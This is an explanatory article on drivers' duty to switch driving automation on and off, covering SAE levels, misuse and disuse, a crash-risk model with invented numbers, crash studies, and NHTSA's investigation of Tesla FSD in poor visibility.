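# Human-automation handoff: the driver's duty to switch driving automation on and off as conditions change

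## What is a driver being asked to do when automation must be switched on and off?

Driving automation is equipment that, while switched on, continuously steers a car and controls its speed. A handoff is any transfer of control between a person and that equipment. In most cars with driving automation, the driver decides when to switch the system on and off, and supervises it while it is on. The equipment works better on some roads and in some weather than in others, so the driver has to judge whether it is fit for use throughout the trip. Crash investigators, regulators and aviation researchers have all studied whether people can do this, which is partly an engineering question and partly a psychological one.

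### One commute, three decisions

A driver commutes forty minutes in a car that can stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead on a motorway. The first stretch is clear and dry, and she switches the automation on. Then the road turns east into a low sun. The glare bothers her and may well affect the car's camera too, but nothing has obviously gone wrong and the automation stays on. A few miles later she sees a bank of fog across the carriageway. Beyond the fog are roadworks, where temporary yellow lines cut across the old white ones. After that the road is clear again, and she can switch the automation back on.

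She has made three kinds of decision on this drive: to switch on, to leave on and to switch off. Switching on is easier than switching off because she already has control, is looking at the road, and can wait another minute with almost no consequence. Switching off has a deadline. To do it well, she has to recognise that the fog is a problem for the system and act while the road directly in front of her still looks fine.

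The driver decides to leave the automation on every second that it runs, though this hardly feels like a decision because she makes it by doing nothing. In the low sun, it was the decision that mattered. Likewise, if she never thinks about the button after the roadworks, she has in effect decided to drive the rest of the way by hand.

### Who does what at each level

The standard vocabulary for dividing up this work comes from J3016, a document published by the engineering society SAE International. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everything, wherever a human could drive). At Level 2, the system supports the driver with both steering and speed, while the driver supervises continually and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3, the system drives by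 itself under defined conditions, and a human has to drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction. At Level 4, the system also drives by itself under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over to keep the risk down. SAE rewrote these one-line descriptions for the new edition and warns that they are not the formal definitions.

The definitions rest on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, meaning everything a person does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international twin of the previous edition, lists six parts:

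- steering
- controlling speed
- monitoring the surroundings
- responding to what turns up in them
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals

A separate function, the fallback, applies when the system fails or the road is no longer suitable for it. Someone or something must then either take over the driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, for instance by parking it on the shoulder.

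SAE lists deciding whether the automation should be on among the user's duties, separately from the six parts. I think this is easy to miss when people describe automation as taking work away from the driver. It does, but it also adds this decision, which drivers don't have to make in cars without automation.

The "defined conditions" are called the operational design domain. A United Nations working paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, defines this as the conditions under which a feature "is designed to operate". These typically include the type of road, the range of speeds, the light and the weather. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, treats a developer's statement of a feature's level and domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. For the car on the commute, the promise might cover motorways with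 clear lane markings in fair weather, which would exclude the roadworks and the fog. The low sun is harder to classify because glare has no clear boundary that a driver could identify.

A level describes the feature in use, not the car, so our driver is at Level 2 on the clear motorway and at Level 0 once she has switched the system off. Her role stays the same whether or not she performs it. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and a gap to the car ahead) is still the driver.

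In the table below, the entries on watching the road and on fallback come from the 2026 wording, and those on engagement come from the table of roles in the 2021 edition.

| Level | Who decides to switch it on? | Who watches the road? | Who is the fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, throughout | The driver, at once |
| 3 | The driver, within limits that the system enforces | The system | The user, after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
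| 4 | The driver or a fleet dispatcher, within limits that the system enforces | The system | The system |

According to SAE's chart for the public, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), features at Levels 3 and 4 will not operate unless all the required conditions are met. At Level 2, which has no such limit, the driver alone determines whether and when it is appropriate to engage or disengage the system.

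Six carmakers (Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen) reached the same division of labour when they jointly developed safety principles for each level. Tellis summarised the results in *CAMP Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. At Level 2 the driver checks that the vehicle is ready, watches for objects and events, decides when to initiate, override or cancel the automation, and serves as the fallback. The only entry listed for the automation at Level 2 is "controllability". At Level 3 the driver still decides when to initiate and cancel, but the system has to detect everything relevant on the road and confirm that it is inside its domain. At Level 4 the system must also block any attempt to start it outside that domain.

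These principles and definitions don't describe every car. A manufacturer may build a Level 2 system that can't be switched on where road conditions are unsuitable, but it may also leave that limit out. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026 by the US crash investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), still lists as open a recommendation that manufacturers restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. In a car without that restriction, the driver has to keep the system off in other conditions.

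### Watching the road and answering a request

For the person in the driver's seat, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE (2022) tells the public that they are driving whenever Level 2 features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At Level 3, the system drives and "you must be available to take over upon request", according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

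Tellis illustrates the difference with a traffic-jam system on a straight road. Debris falls from a truck ahead, which the system cannot handle. If the system is Level 2, it does not have to recognise the problem, and the driver must spot the debris. If it is Level 3, its sensors must detect that the car is nearing the limits of its domain, early enough for a person who has not been watching to take control. The Level 3 user's job is to look out for alerts.

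A Level 3 user must still be receptive to takeover requests, which seems to rule out sleep. The carmakers' principles also require her to determine, even without an alert, whether the vehicle has failed in a way that affects safety, and to take over if it has.

Supervising a Level 2 system also takes more than keeping one's eyes open. A 2025 technical specification from ISO, the international standards body, *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management*, breaks a driver's readiness into availability, engagement in the driving task and the intention to intervene. On the commute, a driver could be awake and looking straight at the fog but have no intention of touching the wheel, because she assumes the car will manage.

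### How control comes back

Once the automation is on, control can return to the driver by choice, through a takeover request, or because the system disengages or fails with little or no warning.

The simplest case is when the driver chooses to switch the automation off. At Levels 2 and 3 the system disengages as soon as she asks it to, so she can pick a moment when the road is quiet and her hands are already on the wheel. She would do this before the fog, if she thought of it in time. Under the carmakers' principles, however, a Level 4 system must deny a request to stop automating if stopping would put the vehicle in a hazardous state.

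A takeover request is the system's signal for the human to take control, and it is the main safeguard at Level 3. In an ISO/SAE example, a traffic-jam system comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle and issues the request, and the user takes over and steers around the wreckage. A Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" between the request and the handoff. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast people can resume control. The carmakers concluded that an interface able to bring back a driver who has left the task "requires invention".

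If the user never responds, some Level 3 systems can pull over when conditions allow, such as when there is a clear shoulder, but Level 3 does not guarantee this. The vehicle may instead have a last-resort feature that stops it in its current path. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a stop when the driver does not appear to be supervising. This is useful, but the driver is still the fallback.

Drivers must also sometimes take back control without warning. In the simplest case, a component fails. For example, adaptive cruise control stops working, and the driver has to resume the whole driving task immediately. In a worse case, the system stays engaged but does not react to something, and control does not return to the driver until the driver takes over.

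In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 in assisted-driving mode ran into the back of a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, and a family of three died. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds and the car failed to detect the trailer. A system cannot warn the driver about an obstacle it has not detected, so the driver's only protection against such failures is to be watching the road already or to have switched the system off beforehand.

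### What people can buy

In the United States, private buyers face these demands only at Level 2 or below. As of April 2026, the NTSB described the features of current consumer vehicles as driver assistance and partial automation, neither of which is above Level 2. It names Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo as makers of Level 2 cars. It also has separate recommendations for Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions while they keep supervising. BlueCruise has also reached smaller markets, including Greece, as the motoring site Autotypos reports in *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*.

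Level 3 has reached private buyers in Europe. China has issued mandatory standards for Level 2, effective January 2027, and for Levels 3 and 4, effective six months later. Chinese carmakers had been selling some assisted-driving systems as "L2.9", which is not an SAE level. Level 4 mostly concerns passengers. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses the robotaxi company Waymo as its example, and a person riding in the back of a robotaxi does not have to supervise it.

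Buyers have trouble telling these categories apart. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of the criticisms of J3016, cites a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues which found that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car before the first Level 3 car had entered the European market. The same study found that names containing "auto" rather than "assist" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely. Kim and colleagues add that hands-off Level 2 systems may be even harder for users to tell from Level 3. That worries me more than the marketing does, because a driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 will stop watching the road in a car that she still has to supervise.

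Specialists make mistakes too. The same review classes lane keeping assistance as Level 1, though SAE leaves it out of the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. The review then describes a feature that keeps the car centred in its lane, but that is lane centring, which SAE does include in the levels.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The usual names for a driver's errors come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose 1997 article *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* dealt with automation in general. By "use" they meant an operator's voluntary decision to turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, trusting automation where it does not deserve trust, and it can lead people to monitor badly. Disuse is neglect, leaving automation off where it would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause. (Their fourth word, "abuse", concerns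 designers and managers who automate a job without regard for what this does to the people left in it.)

Misuse in this sense includes more than breaking the rules in the owner's manual. The driver on the commute misuses the automation if she leaves it on as she drives into the fog, even if the manual never mentions fog. The official investigation of the Jiangxi crash gave over-reliance on the system as a primary cause, along with distraction, and Parasuraman and Riley define misuse in almost the same words.

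Disuse is less likely to be recorded. Suppose the driver correctly switches the automation off for the roadworks but leaves it off afterwards. She drives the last fifteen minutes by hand, tired and drifting towards the lane edge, when the system would have held the lane. Nobody will count this as an error if she arrives safely. If she does leave the road, it will probably be recorded as an ordinary crash, and no one may think to ask why the automation was off.

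So a driver can fail in this duty by using the automation when she shouldn't or by not using it when she should, and trying to avoid one error can produce the other. A driver so frightened by the Jiangxi crash that she never turns the system on avoids misuse completely, but she also loses any benefit it would have given her. Calling a choice "misuse" or "disuse" also assumes that somebody knows the right answer. If we call it misuse when a driver leaves the automation on in thick fog, we imply that she would have done better without it, which isn't obvious because human eyes see poorly in fog.

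## When is switching safer than leaving the automation on or off?

Switching the automation off in fog makes a trip safer only if the driver would do better there than the automation, and by enough to pay for the risk of the handoff. For a driver who uses automation some of the time, the crash risk per mile is

R = Σ p(c) [ q(c) a(c) + (1 − q(c)) h(c) ] + nk

The sum runs over the conditions c she meets, such as clear motorway, fog or roadworks. For each condition, p(c) is its share of her miles and q(c) is the chance the automation is on. The crash rate is a(c) with the automation on and h(c) when she drives by hand. The number of handoffs per mile is n, and k is the crash risk each handoff adds. She controls only q and n with her button.

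### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 95% of miles are driven in ordinary conditions, where the automation has 1 crash per million miles and a human driver has 2. On the other 5%, conditions are degraded, and the rates rise to 20 for the automation and 4 for the driver.

| Strategy | From ordinary miles | From degraded miles | From handoffs | Crashes per million miles |
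|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always by hand | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 2.10 |
| Always automated | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Perfect switching, free handoffs | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Imperfect switching, free handoffs | 1.045 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.645 |
| Imperfect switching, risky handoffs | 1.045 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2.145 |

Leaving the automation on everywhere is slightly safer than never using it, but more than half of the crashes that still happen occur on 5% of the miles. If switching itself added no risk, a driver who always switched correctly would avoid four-fifths of the crashes on those miles.

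The imperfect driver switches the automation off in only half of the degraded miles and needlessly switches it off in 10% of the ordinary ones. If handoffs cause no crashes, she still crashes less often than she would by leaving the automation always on or always off. But if she makes a handoff every 20 miles and one handoff in 100,000 causes a crash, the 50,000 handoffs per million miles add half a crash. Her total rises to 2.145 crashes per million miles, which is more than with either fixed strategy.

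At this handoff risk, she must recognise about 74% of degraded miles for switching to be safer than leaving the automation on. The next section covers how well real drivers recognise them. Safer handoffs would lower this threshold. At about one crash per 164,000 handoffs, she would break even by recognising only half of the degraded miles.

By the same numbers, switching off the automation is safer only if the bad stretch is long enough. Switching to manual for the fog and back to automation afterwards takes two handoffs. Every million times drivers do this, the two handoffs add 20 crashes. Driving by hand prevents 16 crashes per million miles of fog, so the fog must last more than 1.25 miles. On ordinary road, automation prevents only 1 crash per million miles, so a driver who starts in manual control needs more than 20 miles of good road before switching on and later off again is safer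 than staying in manual.

She also has to decide without being sure whether the road ahead is degraded. If handoffs carry no risk, she should switch the automation off once she thinks the chance of that is more than about 6%, because leaving it on when the road is degraded adds sixteen times as much risk as switching it off when the road is fine. With the risky handoffs and two miles of doubtful road, she should wait until she is about 65% sure. Switching off whenever in doubt is good advice only if handoffs are safe or the doubtful stretch is long.

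These thresholds depend on the invented gap between 20 and 4. If the automation had 5 crashes per million degraded miles instead of 20, always-on would come to 1.20, compared with 1.15 for perfect switching, and almost any handoff risk would cancel the benefit of switching.

### What a crash rate at Level 2 measures

At Level 2, a(c) measures the automation and its supervising driver together. For example, a camera may lose the lane markings in low sun. If the driver is watching and corrects the steering each time, hardly any of these failures end in a crash, and a(c) is low. If she is reading her messages, a(c) is much higher, even with the same software in the same light.

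A good system can therefore have a disappointingly high a(c) on an easy road if it makes drivers less attentive. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, cites several studies in which drivers using partial automation (another name for Level 2) did other tasks more often and looked away from the road for longer than when they drove by hand. A carmaker could lower a(c) by improving the sensors or the way the car keeps its driver attentive.

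Drivers also choose which miles to automate, which distorts simple comparisons between driving with automation on and off. Cicchino notes that they use these systems less on sharper curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. If people drive the harder miles themselves, automation will seem safer than it is.

A Level 4 car has no supervising driver, so a(c) describes the system alone. Most of the crash research on specific conditions concerns Level 4, so we can't assume its results apply to a car that someone has to supervise.

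### Crashes by light, weather and manoeuvre

Filling in the formula with real data would require crash counts and mileage for each condition, with the automation on and off. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, points out that US operators have to report crashes to the government but only a few publish their mileage. Without mileage, crash counts can't be turned into rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the federal files for July 2021 to November 2023 hold more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance and nearly 340 of cars with full driving automation. Most of the Level 2 reports involved Teslas, which reflects the size of the fleet more than the risk per mile. The paper does give a rate for human driving, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, which happens to be close to the invented figure for always driving by hand.

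Because the mileage was missing, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven cars. The matched crashes came from the same place or a similar one within five miles, and the analysis controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. It estimated which features distinguished the Level 4 crashes, using odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), 1.99 for turning and 0.335 for rain.

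The odds ratios don't establish that autonomous vehicles struggle with turns and low light, a claim Hope (2024) reported in the trade press article *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds*. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 4 at dusk, while an automated fleet has 0.2 by day and 2 at dusk. Dusk multiplies the fleet's rate by ten and the human rate by two, so with the same mix of miles the odds ratio is 5, even though the fleet's crash rate at dusk is half that of human drivers. A driver deciding whether to take over at dusk needs to compare the two dusk rates, which crash-to-crash comparisons don't provide.

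Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge part of this problem. They write that direct comparison is not viable because the mileage and numbers of the two kinds of vehicle are so unequal, and in their supplement Abdel-Aty and Ding call the frequency of crashes per distance travelled crucial to the study. Their data raise other doubts:

- In the full dataset, which includes Level 2 cars, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes and 4.9% of human ones. The striking result appears only after modelling, and matching by time of day may leave little variation in light for a model to work with.
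- The Level 4 records include crashes that happened while a person was driving. Among the 67 rear-end crashes in which the Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one, 72% happened in conventional mode.
- The explanation they offer for the dawn result, that changing light and shadows confuse the sensors, is a conjecture that they did not test.

Jang's preprint seems at first to contradict the finding on turns. Jang compared the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles in 2021–2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. For crashes involving only one vehicle, the figure was 0.19 to 0.56. The two papers measure different things, since "turning" covers many manoeuvres besides turning across oncoming traffic, and Jang does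 not try to reconcile them. (Jang also describes the matched data as including Level 2 vehicles, but Abdel-Aty and Ding left those out of the matched model.)

Jang also shows how easily crash records can mislead. Operators must report crashes far too minor to involve the police, so these have to be filtered out before comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers. Towing is an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because fleets also tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving themselves. When every tow is counted, reversing crashes appear to make up a share of driverless vehicles' crashes 10.3 times as large as their share of human drivers' crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained above the severity threshold. Jang's own results also have a weakness, because a language model sorted the crashes into types from the operators' written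 accounts, and its labels matched the coded records only 74% of the time. Jang found that such errors could not explain the single-vehicle result, but could check the turning result only indirectly.

Driverless cars do well where mileage data are available. Jang cites Kusano and colleagues (2025), who studied 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That makes a general weakness in turning less likely, at least for Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that a four-city study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers. But these comparisons provide little evidence about fog or low sun, and nobody in a Waymo has to decide when to switch the automation on or off.

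The evidence on Level 2 cars consists mostly of crash patterns. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used clustering to find features that occur together in crash reports. Level 2 crashes happened mostly on highways and tended to involve bad weather and wet roads. Level 2 systems may fail in the wet, drivers may use them a lot in the wet, or rain may make crashes likelier with or without automation. We can't tell which without knowing how many miles were driven on wet roads with automation and how many manually.

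### Does partial automation prevent crashes at all?

In the worked example, the automation was twice as safe as the driver on ordinary roads. The best test of that assumption for Level 2 comes from IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims.

Two HLDI analyses from 2021, summarised by IIHS (2024), found no clear benefit from adding partial automation to forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Nissan Rogues with these two systems had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and adding partial automation brought no further reduction. For BMWs and Minis, the same two systems were associated with a 13% reduction. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25% reduction, but Cicchino later found that these cars had a better emergency braking system too, so the cruise control may not have caused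 the larger reduction. Adding lane centring, which completes the Level 2 system, made no significant difference.

Insurance claims include many car-park scrapes that no motorway system could prevent. Cicchino, of IIHS, therefore used police reports from 17 US states for 2013 to 2022 to count the motorway crashes that Level 2 might prevent, in which a car ran into the one ahead or drifted out of its lane. She divided the number of crashes by mileage estimated from odometer readings, and controlled for state, model year and the driver's age and sex.

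The initial Nissan results favored partial automation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, had a rear-end crash rate 26% lower than Rogues with warning and emergency braking alone. Their lane-departure crash rate was 25% lower than that of Rogues with lane departure prevention alone, which steers only when the car starts to leave its lane. Both estimates were on the edge of statistical significance.

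Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on. The difference should have disappeared there if the system was causing it, but it was larger, at 43% for rear-end crashes and 31% for lane departures. The lane-departure difference on motorways was also greatest in the dark. ProPILOT cars were more likely to have decent headlights, and the people who paid extra for the system may drive differently. BMWs with and without partial automation did not differ significantly in their lane-departure rates.

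A rough calculation supports her doubts. Cicchino cites a trial in which Volvo drivers used their Level 2 system for an average of 8% to 20% of motorway miles, depending on the version. If Nissan owners used theirs about as much, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, a system that prevented every rear-end crash while it was on would cut the total by at most 20%. The measured 26% reduction is too large for the system to have caused, although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow for smaller effects.

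Low use could also hide a benefit. A system that was on for 20% of the miles and prevented 30% of crashes while on would reduce the total by only 6%, and a study of this size would probably miss it. Cicchino could not tell whether the automation was on during any crash, or separate motorway miles from other miles. The cars she studied date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may be better. So the results don't show that partial automation is useless or dangerous. Cicchino concludes that there is "no convincing evidence" that it prevents crashes, and IIHS president David Harkey called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

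(The press release overstates one figure. It credits ProPILOT Rogues with 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than cars without any such equipment, where the adjusted ratio in Cicchino's paper, 0.66, means 34% fewer.)

Switching can make a trip safer than leaving the automation off only if the automation is safer than the driver somewhere. Suppose the automation's crash rate on ordinary roads were 2 per million miles, the same as the driver's, and the rest of the example stayed the same. The always-on rate would rise to 2.90. Perfect switching with risk-free handoffs would come to 2.10, the same as always driving by hand, and every risky handoff would raise that rate. A driver might still want the automation on for comfort, but she would be accepting some risk in exchange.

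### When leaving a useful aid off makes sense

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predicted in *A Framework of Automation Use* that people's use of an automated aid would depend on how its reliability compares with that of doing the job by hand, which is the gap between a and h in the formula. But an aid can be more reliable than its user and still not be worth switching on, because switching takes time and effort.

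The engineer Alex Kirlik made this argument in a journal article (Kirlik, 1993). His earlier technical report, *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991), describes the experiment behind it. Volunteers flew a simulated scout helicopter in half-hour sessions, looking for cargo and enemy craft. Those who worked alone also had to type commands to four other helicopters. The scout's autopilot was slower than a good human pilot and burned more fuel, so the designers expected people to engage it while they typed and fly by hand the rest of the time.

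None of the five solo volunteers did this. Two used the autopilot nearly all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two switched it on and off, regardless of whether they were typing.

The reason seems to have been the time it took to set up the autopilot. To engage it, the volunteer had to mark a destination on a map, which took 5 to 10 seconds, while most typing took only 5 to 15. Some messages were also urgent, and the volunteer could lose a helicopter by delaying.

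Kirlik then calculated what an ideal operator would have done. His model gives one point for each second of flight on autopilot, more or less than one for flight by hand depending on the pilot's skill, and none while the operator is setting up the autopilot or typing with nobody flying. It can also subtract points for each second a message waits. Typing takes 10 seconds on average, and the next message to type comes about 40 seconds after the last one is finished.

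For a pilot who is 40% better than the autopilot and whose messages can wait without penalty, the best strategy depends on how long the autopilot takes to engage. If it takes one second, she does best to use it for every message, which earns about 1.3 points per second. If it takes more than seven seconds, it is better to ignore the autopilot and let the helicopter coast to a stop while she types, which earns 1.1. When message delays are heavily penalized, switching is best only if the autopilot engages in a second or less. If it takes longer, the ideal operator picks one mode and stays in it, as three of the five volunteers had done.

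Kirlik did not claim that his volunteers made such calculations, and he admitted that the harm from a delayed message was hard to measure. Driving also differs from his task. Most drivers can engage a Level 2 system much faster than his volunteers could program a waypoint, and a car that nobody is steering does not coast safely to a stop. Kirlik's autopilot was meant to free its user for other work, but a driver using a Level 2 system has to keep watching the road. That removes much of the benefit of switching the system on, leaving comfort and whatever safety it adds.

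The commuter who left her automation off after the roadworks was right to do so unless she was tired, even though it looked like disuse. At 60 mph, her last fifteen minutes covered fifteen miles, and in the original invented example she needed more than twenty miles of automated driving to offset the risk of switching on and off again. If fatigue had raised her own crash rate from 2 to 3 per million miles, ten miles would have been enough, and she should have switched it on.

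## Can a driver know in advance where the automation will perform worse?

In the worked example, a driver had to recognise about 74% of the degraded miles before switching made her safer than leaving the automation on. The share that real drivers recognise is hard to measure, because nobody records the uneventful trip of a driver who sees fog coming and switches off in time. Researchers can study what drivers believe about their cars, and investigators can examine the crashes of drivers who left the automation on.

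### Limits that show and limits that don't

Drivers can easily predict that the automation may perform worse at roadworks. A manual can name them, signs announce them well ahead, and the driver can see the temporary yellow lines as clearly as the camera can. She only has to know that a system that follows lane markings will have trouble with two sets of them.

Fog and low sun come on gradually, so a manual that warns against fog doesn't tell the driver how thick is too thick. That depends on how far ahead the system can still detect a stopped car. At 60 mph, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes firmly needs about 100 metres to stop. If fog has cut the camera's useful range to 80 metres, the car can't stop in time for a stationary lorry, even though it is still following the lane perfectly. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for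 the greatest distances at which the company's system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The driver would need much the same figures to decide when to switch the system off, but she doesn't have them.

Other limits leave no sign on the road at all. The sun can strike a camera behind the windscreen at an angle where the roof or the visor shades the driver's eyes. The software can lose track of the car ahead while she sees it clearly. Some cars draw the vehicles they have detected on a screen, but to spot a missing one she would have to look away from the road and compare. (Displays of the system's confidence, which might help, come up later.)

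A driver may also face situations she has never met with the automation on, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The manual may not mention them, so she has to guess how well the automation will handle them.

A driver will probably judge by how hard she would find the situation herself, which is a poor guide. When she sees two red lights moving together in haze, she infers a lorry, and she knows it is still there if she loses sight of it. Camera software starts from brightness values. Direct sun can push part of the sensor to its maximum, leaving no information in that part of the picture about what is behind the glare. Fog reduces the contrast between a vehicle and its background, so software that learned mostly from clear pictures may treat a pale shape as empty road.

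A driver may also feel uneasy in conditions the automation can handle. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only what the vehicle "cannot clear", and the letter notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. A driver who switches the automation off whenever she feels uneasy may therefore drive some dark, wet miles by hand unnecessarily, and leave it on in glare that doesn't bother her.

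How much this matters depends on what share of the degraded miles are visibly degraded. With the earlier invented numbers, suppose she recognises 95% of the visibly degraded miles and 20% of the other degraded miles. She reaches the 74% threshold only if nearly three-quarters of the degraded miles are visibly degraded. If only half are, she recognises 57.5% of all degraded miles and would do better to leave the automation on throughout.

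### The Tesla investigation

A car could make up for what the driver can't see by monitoring its own sensors. Engineers call it degradation detection when a system detects that its sensing has become worse and, ideally, warns the driver while she still has time to act. This is hard to build with cameras alone, because the software has only the images themselves to judge their reliability by. A white patch may be fog, bright sky or the side of a trailer, and a lane that looks empty may contain a car the software has missed. Radar would give the system a separate source of data to check the cameras against.

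NHTSA has been investigating how well this works in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras to see the road. It opened the investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), four Teslas had crashed after entering sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash injured someone. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for "selection of the operational design domain", which means deciding when the automation should be on.

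On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the other seven from mandatory crash reports or the press. It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

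The alleged defect also changed. In 2024 NHTSA was asking whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility, and it is now asking whether the system detects its own degraded state and warns the driver. A Level 2 system that can't drive in fog may be acceptable if it warns the driver in time, but a driver can't compensate for a weakness that neither she nor the car has detected.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras or gave no alert until just before impact, so a driver who relied on the car to warn her would have waited too long. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

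Tesla introduced its degradation detection in mid-2021, when it began dropping radar. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when the update had gone out or which cars had it, and it was concerned about the updated system too.

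The July 2026 letter, which made 24 requests to Tesla, states that the drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that their cars had entered conditions in which FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening. Better alerts might make drivers aware of the conditions, but a driver who believes that the car is in charge may take even a good alert as information about the car rather than an instruction to intervene.

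In its letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requested any safety testing of the change. It wanted to know, too, what Tesla gave up to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause.

Designers of these alerts have to trade off missed warnings against false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of degraded miles and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. If 5% of all miles are degraded, as in the earlier example, just over half of its alerts are false. Drivers will soon resent or ignore a chime that is wrong that often, and a designer may be tempted to make it quieter, but then drivers are more likely to miss the correct alerts too. NHTSA wants to find out, among other things, whether Tesla reasoned this way.

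The request that has drawn the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given NHTSA. The agency wants every message, test record and report connected with it, because the document seems relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The letter doesn't describe what the document contains, and the title alone proves little.

### Tesla's answer, and what nine crashes can show

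Tesla has made public only a little of its defence. The company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently, arguing that disclosure would benefit competitors and that hostile parties could use the material to smear the brand (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is entirely confidential.

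Tesla labels FSD as partial automation and tells buyers in a footnote on its website that they must actively supervise it. During an earnings call in April 2025, the company also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that, it said, eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to NHTSA's closing document for the first stage (2026). The agency has since asked which cars have the method and whether it would have helped in each crash. Even if the method works in glare, that doesn't show that the cameras work well in fog or dust.

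Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the answers on the individual crashes, photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the alerts. An October article in Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, described the investigation as still under way. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described three more fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

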